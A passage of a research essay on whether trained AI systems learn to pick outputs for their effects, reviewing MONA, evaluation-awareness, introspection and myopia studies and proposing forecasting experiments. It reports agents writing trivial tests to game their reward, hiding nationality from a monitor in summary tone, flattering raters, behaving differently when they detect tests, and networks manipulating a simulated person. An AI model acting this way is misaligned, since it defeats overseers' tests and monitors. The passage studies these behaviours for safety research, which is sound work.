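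The researchers also tried context swapping as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that sets up a later benefit in one copy leaves before the benefit arrives, and another learner receives it. In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

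A third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Recommenders trained this way caused more change than ordinary ones with the same accuracy when that accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Context swapping did not work well in this environment.

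The tests show that the choice of training algorithm can expose an incentive without any change to the loss, but not that the systems understood their influence. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable parameter, so it could not have represented a future self. Selection made it behave as if it were investing, much as evolution can produce a plant that stores food for winter. The recommender experiment is weaker evidence about real services, because Krueger and colleagues wrote the rules for how recommendations changed users.

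### How reinforcement learning supplies the influence term

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. In the bank example, suppose the forecaster draws each forecast at random from a narrow bell curve with mean m, publishes it, and receives a penalty equal to the forecast's squared error. REINFORCE, a standard RL algorithm, then makes forecasts more likely if they led to lower penalties. If we ignore the limits at 0 and 1, the average update follows the slope 0.35 − m, which is the full gradient from the earlier table.

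The algorithm doesn't need a model of depositors, because it compares the penalties that followed different published forecasts, and those penalties already reflect how depositors reacted. A developer who wanted the performatively optimal forecast could use this method, or could estimate how depositors respond and calculate the best forecast from that estimate.

A reward for influence still does not determine how the system produces the rewarded output. If every bank responded in the same way, the network could learn to always forecast 1. But banks differ, and when the response has a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.75, the best forecast is 0.15 instead of 1. To do well on thousands of different banks, a system could memorise a separate answer for each kind, or it could learn how depositors respond and calculate the answer. The more varied the cases, the more bits calculating saves over memorising,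 so such training can reward both the representation of influence (I in the earlier sum) and the search for the best output (S).

In longer tasks, this also applies to later steps. If an RL agent writes a file in its first step and uses it in its tenth, its reward depends on both steps, and training credits the first step with the final result. If the task involves people, or simulations of people, the reward can also depend on how they respond to what the agent wrote earlier. A system trained only to fix software may learn a lot about its influence on files but almost nothing about its influence on depositors.

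Even single-step training can reward a model for influencing a person. Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer answers that agree with their beliefs. The model then learns to flatter, because its reward depends on how its answer affects the rater.

One possible remedy is to change the score so that the best forecast is also nearly honest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can be done for questions with two outcomes if the forecast's influence has a known limit. The scoring rules required are impractical, because they must penalise errors at some probabilities exponentially more than errors at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even where the method works, a system that maximises its score still favours some self-consistent forecasts over others.

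### Withholding the signal with MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed the training instead. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the researchers developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. Ordinary RL trains each action to maximise:

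reward now + expected later rewards

MONA trains it to maximise:

reward now + an overseer's approval of the action

The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, but must not observe its results. An agent can therefore learn to follow a long plan if the overseer thinks each step is sensible, but it gets no credit for a step whose benefits the overseer does not foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use causal graphs like those described earlier to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An agent trained with ordinary RL has an incentive to control all of them.

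They compared the two methods in three environments. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as checking only that an empty list gives 0, followed by code that always returned 0. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code. The results came from ten training runs with each method.

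In another environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers set up the task so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with more doubt. Changing only the nationality changed its decisions. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

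Ordinary RL developed this method in stages. The first version slanted the summary in a way that needed little coordination with the decision step. A better version, which emerged later in training, depended on the two steps working together. This is close to what LCDT forbids, since the summary step gained its reward by influencing the system's own later decision. This result does not prove that the model represented its later self, because the two steps could have adapted to each other gradually.

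The third environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, but the fully myopic agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents needed to look further ahead to perform well, but over a range of planning horizons they still solved the task without blocking the camera.

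### When approval leaves a tie

In a 2025 episode of his podcast, Daniel Filan asked the MONA researcher David Lindner why the myopic model had not written trivial tests as well. If the overseer checks only whether tests are correct, trivial and thorough tests earn the same approval. Trivial tests are also shorter, so a preference for simple outputs might favour them.

Lindner answered that the model initially tended to write reasonable tests, and MONA gave it no incentive to stop. He also thought the language model that graded the tests probably gave thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run an experiment with a grader that rewarded correctness alone. With such a grader, MONA would have removed the reward for influence and left the choice to inductive bias, as fixed data do for the bank forecaster.

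In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still did not mention it openly, and hid the information in the tone of the summary as before. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject, and that this tendency shaped which strategies RL explored.

The approval also has to remain independent of outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would respond to nationality. The approval now depended on how the summary affected the decision, which brought back the influence term. If approval exactly equalled the expected later rewards, MONA's objective would be identical to that of ordinary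 RL.

A human overseer can reintroduce the problem by rewarding an action for its imagined outcome. Filan raised Richard Ngo's objection, which uses the example of an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book, and approves because it seems likely to sell, without realising that it will be propaganda. The reward then favours the start of a harmful long-term plan, even though training optimises only one step ahead. This happens only if the overseer misjudges the plan, so MONA's protection depends on how well people can tell good plans from bad ones.

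One drawback of MONA is that an agent trained this way will not learn brilliant strategies that its overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, because they consider the risks from those systems limited. MONA also does not prevent a harmful action that earns its reward in a single step, such as flattering a rater, and it does not remove goals that the model already has. If earlier training has given a model a lasting character, the model may pursue long-term plans that MONA never rewarded.

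## What trained language models know about themselves and their effects

Language models offer the most direct evidence on these disputes, because researchers can search their training text, question them at different stages of training and alter their activations while they run. Most published studies measure whether a model has learned facts about itself or treats those facts as describing itself, rather than whether it chooses answers because of the effects they will have.

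### How much training text describes AI systems

Maxwell's case for dualism started from the premise that most training data contain nothing about the model being trained. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured how much of a web-based training set concerns AI of any kind. Their keyword filter flagged 9.30% of the data, or about 46.5 billion of 500 billion tokens. This is probably an overestimate, because they designed the filter to catch all 230 of their hand-labelled examples of AI systems and other non-human minds in conflict with people, and accepted false alarms as long as it removed less than a tenth of the data. For example, one flagged document is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on networking.

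With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a self-model broke even if it helped with ten million tokens, which is only one in 4,650 of the flagged tokens. But most of this text is easier to predict with a description of AI systems in general, which a model can learn without connecting it to itself.

Text in which an AI speaks about itself is much rarer. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted exact phrases in four bodies of text. The Pile is a pretraining collection that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, and Dolma is a later, larger one. The other two are small datasets for post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. One contains example dialogues for the model to imitate, and the other contains pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as the one training teaches the model to favour.

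| Occurrences per billion tokens | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The set of dialogues contains "as an AI language model" roughly 1,700 times, while Dolma, which is about four thousand times the size, contains it roughly 700 times. Phrases that report a chatbot's speech, such as "the chatbot said", are also rare in pretraining text, occurring 1,415 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens. These counts are sure to be too low, because exact phrases miss most of the ways in which people describe a chatbot, just as the keyword filter's figure is sure to be too high.

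### Adding and removing text about AI systems

Tice and colleagues also tested how this text affects the models trained on it. They compared four language models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on data with the natural amount of text about AI. For another, they replaced the flagged documents with other text. The remaining two were trained on the natural data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes decision, choosing well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

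Each model then answered thousands of questions addressed to an AI assistant. Every question offered one action that developers would want and one misaligned action, such as making a successor model loyal to the assistant's own values. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in only some of the questions.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered | Misaligned choices, scenarios not covered |
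|---|---|---|
| Natural amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Natural amount plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Natural amount plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI systems had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios that no document described and persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on natural text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as spreading them throughout.

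The effects are large, but Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, and two-option questions are a crude measure of behaviour. Contrary to the overall pattern, after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI systems chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on natural text.

The synthetic documents describe other AI systems, not the model in training, but the model draws on them when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. Third-person text can therefore affect a model's own answers, which is consistent with the weak version of the salience hypothesis, that the frequency of a subject in the data can change which procedure is simpler. This does not show that the model identifies itself with the systems described, because it may be predicting what a character called "an AI assistant" would do. Tice and colleagues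 describe their questions as a measure of this prediction. They varied what the documents said about the choices of AI systems, but did not isolate the effect of text about how people react to an AI's outputs.

### When a model starts to write as an AI

Base models, which have had no post-training, rarely write as AI systems. Šekrst sampled 42,500 continuations from Pythia-410M, a small model trained on the Pile, and found 62 in which an AI refers to itself in the first person, all of them accidents of wording. When a prompt asked "Are you conscious?", the model continued the text as a human speaker, such as someone discussing meditation.

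The base version of OLMo 2 1B, trained on later text, had learned much more about chatbots. It referred to AI systems in the third person in 29% of its continuations. First-person references were about a fifteenth as common, and 74% of them came in response to prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. When the prompt stated the question directly, only 0.8% of continuations contained a first-person reference.

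This is close to what Maxwell expected of a predictor trained on fixed text. The model could describe a machine that talks about itself, but it didn't apply the description to itself. Training did little to encourage this, since people wrote nearly all of the text, and a model that took every "I" to mean a language model would have predicted that text badly.

After post-training on the example dialogues, about 0.65 billion tokens in all, the share of continuations with a first-person AI reference rose from 1.8% to 31.1%. In the finished assistant, first-person references were almost twice as common as third-person ones. Four trillion tokens of later pretraining text had not taught the model to speak as an AI in the first person, though Šekrst had expected them to.

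The new way of talking depends heavily on format. Assistants receive text with markers that show whose turn it is, and without them the finished model's rate of first-person AI references fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Its account of itself also varied with the request. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a direct question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. When asked for a diary entry "as yourself", it described a human day in 24 of 25 cases.

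Šekrst compares the change to a novelist's switch from third person to first, which doesn't turn the novelist into the character. That reading seems right for these small models. Šekrst leaves open whether an assistant with far more parameters and post-training might give a steadier account of itself.

The dependence on format offers limited reassurance, because a deployed assistant nearly always receives the markers. Any connection they provide between "the chatbot" and "I" is therefore in place when the model has real users. As argued earlier, one sentence in a prompt might be enough to link a model to a description of its predecessors. In OLMo 2, a few formatting symbols provide much of that link.

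### Predicting one's own answers

A model with a self-model should be able to say what it would do. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) recounts that the models could then describe the habit in statements like "The code I write is insecure". The models had therefore learned a fact about themselves from examples of the behaviour. But an outside observer could have learned the same fact from those examples, so the result doesn't require special access to the model's own workings.

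Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for such access in *Looking Inward*. They asked a model about the answer it would give to a hypothetical prompt, such as what the answer's second character would be, and did not let the model write out any reasoning. They fine-tuned this model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a different model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour. If both models rely only on what they learned from the examples, neither should be consistently better at predicting the first model's answers.

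| Model whose behaviour is the target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage holds in both directions, so it can't come from one model being generally better at the task. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without training it on new questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

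They suggest that the model simulates itself. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", it might work out in its middle layers that it would continue with "Fuji", and in later layers that the second character is "u". They didn't look inside the models to check. If they are right, the network reuses its ordinary computation to answer a question about itself, as Hubinger expected. This is an easy case, though, because finding the second letter of a word probably takes few layers.

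The ability had clear limits. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after fine-tuning, they couldn't predict the length of their own responses or the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user (76.5% to 74.5%). Fine-tuning didn't consistently improve results on the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024), which measures what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, and it didn't help models coordinate with copies of themselves.

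A model that simulates itself doesn't necessarily recognize that it is the one being simulated, either. Like the chess program, it could use its own machinery to predict every writer, and its predictions would be best when it was the writer. The word "you" in the question doesn't show that the model recognizes itself, because Binder and colleagues also addressed the second model as "you" while training it to give the first model's answers.

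### Later tests of privileged access

Researchers have since disagreed about whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an equally well-informed outsider lacks. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* concludes that models lack such access to their knowledge of language. It also warns that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in training data or inductive biases, rather than because it introspects.

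*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests whether models can judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. A model could infer a high temperature from a strange sentence it wrote, but so could any other reader. The paper therefore compares the model with another model given the same prompt and sentence, and counts the first model's judgment as introspection only if it judges the temperature more accurately.

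Two papers from early 2026 support the claim that models have privileged access to themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped outside models predict that behaviour better than explanations written by models from other families, even stronger ones. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first, so a model's access to its own written reasoning may not fully explain it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, although success didn't transfer simply from one model or task to another.

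More recent results have been less favourable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats the comparison from *Looking Inward* with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model learned to judge claims about how its own answers, and the other model's, would change if the prompt changed. Training improved the predictions considerably, but each model was no better at predicting changes in its own answers than the other model was.

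*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) covers a wider range of behaviour. Models predicted how often they would act in a certain way on various evaluations. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when the models had only an abstract description of the evaluation, 0.19 when they saw a record of their past behaviour, and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions instead. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. The models did no better with their own records than with another model's.

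These results can all be true, because a model may have some access to its next few words, which it can compute in a single pass, but very little access to its general tendencies, which show up only over many situations. Access to the next few words might be enough for a forecaster that outputs one number, since it could work out the forecast it was about to give and then consider that forecast's effects. But models mostly needed special training to do well at such tasks, and none of these tests measured whether models could predict the effects of their answers.

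### Noticing changes inside the network

A stricter method is to change a model's internal state and see whether its reports change too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength.

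Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to identification. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if it were the model's answer. When asked about it, the model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have compared the output with its earlier internal state to decide whether the output was its own. A forecaster could use such a comparison to recognize its own forecast, but it would need further information to work out what readers will do with it.

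Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the results of the detection experiment have a simpler explanation. A model might notice only that something is unusual, without detecting that anyone has tampered with its activations. They added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which reproduced Lindsey's pattern of results, often reported this as an injected thought. Even when "manipulation of the prompt" was one of the available answers, the models couldn't distinguish it from tampering with their activations.

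Singh and colleagues raise a similar problem for tests in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell nearly to that of always guessing the most common label.

Other replications in open models fall between these positions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that the effect is highly sensitive to wording but that some evidence of introspection remains after several controls. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% without background information to 37.9% after it read a document in favour of introspection, while the same kind of document helped Qwen-32B. Because a change of prompt can halve accuracy, this ability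 is hard to describe as a stable part of how a model represents itself.

Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude, and their extra condition is more relevant to detecting injected thoughts than to the "bread" experiment. Opus 4 and 4.1 were also the strongest models Lindsey tested, and he expects the ability may grow as models improve. For now, the experiments show that some models' reports depend on their internal states, at least occasionally. In Byrnes's terms, injection experiments test whether a system knows what it is doing, not whether it knows how that affects the world.

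### Recognising a test

A model can also have information about its present situation, such as whether it is being tested. This matters for the bank forecaster because a consequentialist that survives training on historical cases needs some way to tell those cases from live ones.

Open models can also tell tests from real conversations, but not very well. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best open model scored 0.714, below an earlier human score of 0.819, and models with two billion parameters or fewer were close to guessing. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, added 0.05 to 0.17 to the score, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

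In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models. They found a direction in the activations that separated prompts addressed to a real user from prompts addressed to an evaluator. They then used this direction to sort ordinary conversations from benchmark questions, and at the best layer it scored above 0.7 in every model. Part of this score may reflect style, because benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversations in style as well as purpose.

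For the Olmo 3 models, Heidari and colleagues repeated the tests after each stage of training. The internal distinction was already present in the base models and became clearer after fine-tuning on dialogues. They also had another language model read three answers to each of 1,000 test prompts and look for signs that the model that wrote them had recognised a test.

| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Any sign of recognising a test | Explicit or strategic signs |
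|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90% | 0.53% |
| After example dialogues | 3.37% | 0.07% |
| After preference training | 3.83% | 0.13% |
| After training to reason | 6.10% | 0.13% |

The total rose almost sevenfold, but the entire increase came from answers that the judge rated weak or ambiguous. Explicit signs were rare throughout. What the models wrote also correlated only weakly with their activations, at most 0.19 in any model. Pushing the activations in the "evaluation" direction did make the models write about being tested more often, so the representation can affect the output.

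Reinforcement learning can have a much larger effect. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, described joint work with OpenAI. The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one experimental run. The model sometimes speculated in its reasoning about what the scoring might reward. These percentages aren't comparable with those for Olmo 3, because the prompts and scoring methods differ.

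A comparison of two Olmo models better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that the only difference in training between Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think was about three more weeks of reinforcement learning for the later model, which mentioned being evaluated roughly twice as often. The two share a base model and training data. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports a similar trend in OpenAI's o3 and newer models, where this kind of reasoning increased across varied environments during training aimed at capabilities.

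Developers aimed this training at task performance, and nothing in these accounts suggests they meant to teach models about tests. A likely reason for the increase is that guessing the grading criteria helps models earn reward. If so, reinforcement learning gives models a use for facts they had already learned in pretraining.

Recognising a test also changes behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that suppressing evaluation awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and that adding it made it less common. The model could be a consequentialist that behaves well because it expects someone to act on the results. It could equally have learned a habit of writing more carefully in contexts that look like tests, as students do in exams without thinking each time about what a grade is worth.

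The present level of accuracy would make the consequentialist bank forecaster's predictions worse. If it mistook one historical case in ten for a live one, its average error would rise from 0.16 to 0.224. However, telling a news archive from a live request may be much easier than telling a benchmark from a conversation, and training would sharpen any distinction that lowered the error.

### From self-knowledge to choosing by effects

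The claim that a learned world model leaves out the learner is too strong for today's assistants. Their pretraining text contains a lot about AI systems, post-training teaches them to apply some of it to themselves, and a few experiments suggest that they can use information about their own processing. Maxwell's position is more plausible for base models, which described chatbots much more readily than they spoke as chatbots.

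In the bank example, the model most needs to know that its own forecast could frighten depositors, and the evidence is weakest for this kind of knowledge. A language model has probably learned from ordinary text that alarming forecasts have this effect, and an assistant can usually state that it is an AI with users. It would still have to combine these facts when choosing a forecast, and none of the measurements above tests whether models do that with their effects on readers.

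*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) separates some of these abilities on a scale of situational awareness. A system at the lowest level can identify itself as an AI. At the fourth level, it reasons about how its outputs will affect its future, and at the fifth, it predicts its own behaviour. According to the paper, current frontier models have reached the lowest level and have an emerging ability to recognise their context. Models don't have to gain these abilities in order, though. Those in *Looking Inward* learned to predict some of their own behaviour without any sign of strategic reasoning about their future.

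Even complete self-knowledge wouldn't show that a model selects outputs for their effects. A model forecasting a bank failure could correctly explain how depositors will react to its number and still answer 0.2, because training taught it to report the chance of failure if there were no forecast. Conversely, Krueger and colleagues' one-parameter agent exploited its effect on later rounds without having a self-model.

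The closest evidence of selection for effects concerns reward. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes tasks in which hints about what earns reward conflict with direct instructions. During reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the model increasingly followed the hints. A model that predicts the reward for each possible answer and picks the best would behave this way, but so would a model that has learned the rule "when the prompt mentions a score, do what the score favours", because training rewarded that rule too. A model can apply this rule without forecasting consequences, and it would ignore the depositors unless the prompt tied them to the score.

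## Experiments that could tell which procedure training selected

To find out whether a model chooses outputs for their effects, an experimenter has to test it in a setting where its output affects something, and work out in advance what each kind of forecaster would say. Existing tests of language models do only part of this.

### Earlier tests of myopia

In *Steering Behaviour*, Murphy and Megan call a language model myopic if it picks each token only to reduce its loss on that token. A non-myopic model would accept a higher loss on one token to get a lower total loss over several. They asked models to choose at random between answer A, an abusive message full of conspiracy theories, and answer B, a friendly greeting. The letters themselves are harmless, so a model that avoided "A" might be looking ahead to the message it would then have to write.

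Across 1,088 such prompts, three of four InstructGPT models (OpenAI's early instruction-following models) leaned clearly towards the friendly option. The GPT-3 models they were fine-tuned from showed almost no preference. The prompts combined about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates, so they amount to far fewer than 1,088 independent tests.

Murphy and Megan first took the models' lean away from the abusive option as evidence of non-myopia, then thought of a simpler explanation. A model that never looks past the next token could still avoid "A" because that letter appears next to abusive text in the prompt. They began a follow-up comparing prompts that require only a letter as the answer with prompts that imply the model will have to repeat the whole message. If models avoided the abusive option more strongly when they would have to repeat it, looking ahead would be the better explanation.

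Commenters doubted that this would work. One pointed out that a plain next-token predictor would also avoid abuse if its prompt described an assistant that never offends, and that fine-tuning a model to imitate that predictor would produce the same tendency without the prompt. Another objection is that, on fixed text, giving every token its true probability minimises both the loss on each token and the total loss. A perfectly trained text predictor therefore gains nothing by predicting one token less accurately to predict a later one better, and its probabilities can't show whether it would do so.

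Researchers have also asked models about their preferences. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models' answers favored giving up short-term gains for long-term ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes similar questions, with instructions to answer either as someone who wants immediate gratification or as someone who values long-term benefits. If an instruction like that decides the answer, the question measures which character the model is playing. The rewards are also hypothetical, so the answer doesn't affect what anyone receives.

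*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* proposes fine-tuning a language model in the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used, in which cooperating now increases the reward one step later. The model would receive reward for its present move only, and the paper would treat cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. Cooperation seems to be weaker evidence than that, because simple Q-learning agents sometimes cooperated under the same kind of reward. The fine-tuning algorithm could produce the cooperation by itself.

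*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that training the language model Kimi with reinforcement learning in games against a copy of itself did shift its views towards causal decision theory. But none of these tests involves a forecast that readers act on. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of whether language models prefer self-fulfilling forecasts.

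### Training on a tie, then publishing the forecast

One experiment would recreate the tie between the procedures in a simulated world. Each bank has warning signs, which determine its chance of failing if no forecast is published, and a nervousness score, which determines how strongly its depositors react to a published forecast. A small transformer first trains on records of banks. For some of these banks, a fictional newspaper, the Gazette, published another forecaster's numbers, so the transformer can learn how depositors respond. It then trains by making its own forecasts, but only for past banks about which nobody published anything.

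In the test, the input states that the Gazette will print the network's forecast, and the simulator lets depositors react. The results never go back into training. For a bank with a 0.2 chance of failure without a forecast, the procedures give these answers:

| Slope of depositors' response | Influence-blind | Self-consistent | Full consequentialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
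| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The consequentialist's forecast falls to 0 as depositors become more nervous, then jumps to 1 once the slope passes 0.6. A network that had only learned to make alarming forecasts wouldn't produce this pattern.

The experimenter also needs to know whether the network can predict how depositors will react to its forecast. Conditional forecasts, the subject of *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), can test this. The network gives the probability of failure if the Gazette prints 0.1 and if it prints 0.9. If both answers are right and the network still forecasts 0.2, it can predict its influence on the depositors but doesn't use it.

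Training some networks on the forecasts of a simulated analyst who knows the warning signs but not the nervousness scores would test the imitation view. The four views then imply different results.

| View | Predicted live forecasts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness needs extra machinery | The consequentialist's, once the network understands depositors | Blind forecasts from networks that answer the conditional questions correctly |
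| A learned world model omits the learner | Blind, or adjusted for what "the forecaster" usually says | Self-consistent or consequentialist forecasts after training on fixed records |
| A self-model merges with the predictor | Self-consistent, if the records describe the network in detail | Networks that predict their own forecasts well but treat them as another machine's |
| Imitators don't weigh consequences | Whatever the analyst would say | Forecasts that follow the nervousness score, which the analyst doesn't know |

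Defenders of the extra-machinery view could fairly object that a network this small has never learned to search. Half the networks should therefore first learn to win simple games by comparing actions. If those networks became consequentialists and the others did not, the order of training would matter more than the length of the procedure.

Each condition also needs many runs. If 20 networks with different random starting points all forecast blindly, the true share of consequentialists could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a share above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no consequentialists, which is feasible for very small networks.

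The formula for depositors' reactions matters as well. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes two, where p is the original probability and x is the forecast:

drift: αx + (1 − α)p

reversion: 0.5w + (1 − w)p, where w = 4(x − 0.5)²

Under drift, the outcome moves towards the forecast. A forecast of p is then accurate, so drift can't distinguish a blind forecaster from a self-consistent one. Under reversion, extreme forecasts push the outcome towards 0.5, as when voters stay home because their candidate seems certain to win. If p is 0.2, the blind forecast is 0.2, the self-consistent one is about 0.27 and the consequentialist's is about 0.32. The gaps are small, but reversion is useful because the consequentialist's forecast moves towards the middle instead of an extreme.

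Cases with several self-consistent forecasts can show whether a network favors some of them over others. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that any rule a system uses to choose among them gives it a way to steer the world. In the bank-run example, where the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the choice should vary with the random starting point if nothing selects for results. A consequentialist would reject all three and publish 1, because the bank would then fail about 95% of the time and the expected squared error would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

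Hudson has trained small networks in a related setting. A network predicted the outcomes of eight possible actions, and a simulated person tended to choose the action with the most attractive prediction. Only the prediction for the chosen action counted towards the score. This scoring rewards a network for steering the person away from unpredictable actions. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. If the network reports both probabilities accurately, the person takes the first action and the expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it instead reports that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the person takes the second and the expected score rises to −0.56.

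When Hudson included the influence term in the gradient, the networks learned to manipulate. Their accuracy on chosen actions rose the most, but their accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the person stopped getting better results. Hudson also trained networks on a zero-sum score, which rewards a predictor only for being more accurate than a rival. Those networks kept improving on both kinds of accuracy.

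Hudson supplied the influence term directly, so the experiment doesn't show what inductive bias would select without it. It does provide networks known to manipulate, and a new test should be able to detect them. Hudson lists generalisation from historical data as a separate route to manipulation, and the Gazette experiment would test it.

### Looking for a threshold in self-referential data

Only the omission view predicts that the share of self-referential tokens needed to make a self-model worth having falls as the training set grows.

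Suppose the self-model takes 100,000 bits and saves 0.1 bits per relevant token, so that it breaks even at a million tokens.

| Tokens in the training set | Share of self-referential tokens at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 1% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.01% |

These numbers are invented, but an experiment could measure the real threshold by training small language models on simulated text and varying the share at each size. If the threshold stayed at 1% of the text at every size, description length would be the wrong explanation. A gradual rise would be weaker evidence against that explanation, because a network can learn about itself one fact at a time.

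The experiment should separately vary three kinds of text: descriptions of the system, its past outputs, and records that pair its forecasts with withdrawals. It should measure the network's loss on unseen text about the system, which shows whether the network has a self-model, and its live forecasts, which show whether it applies that model to its present output.

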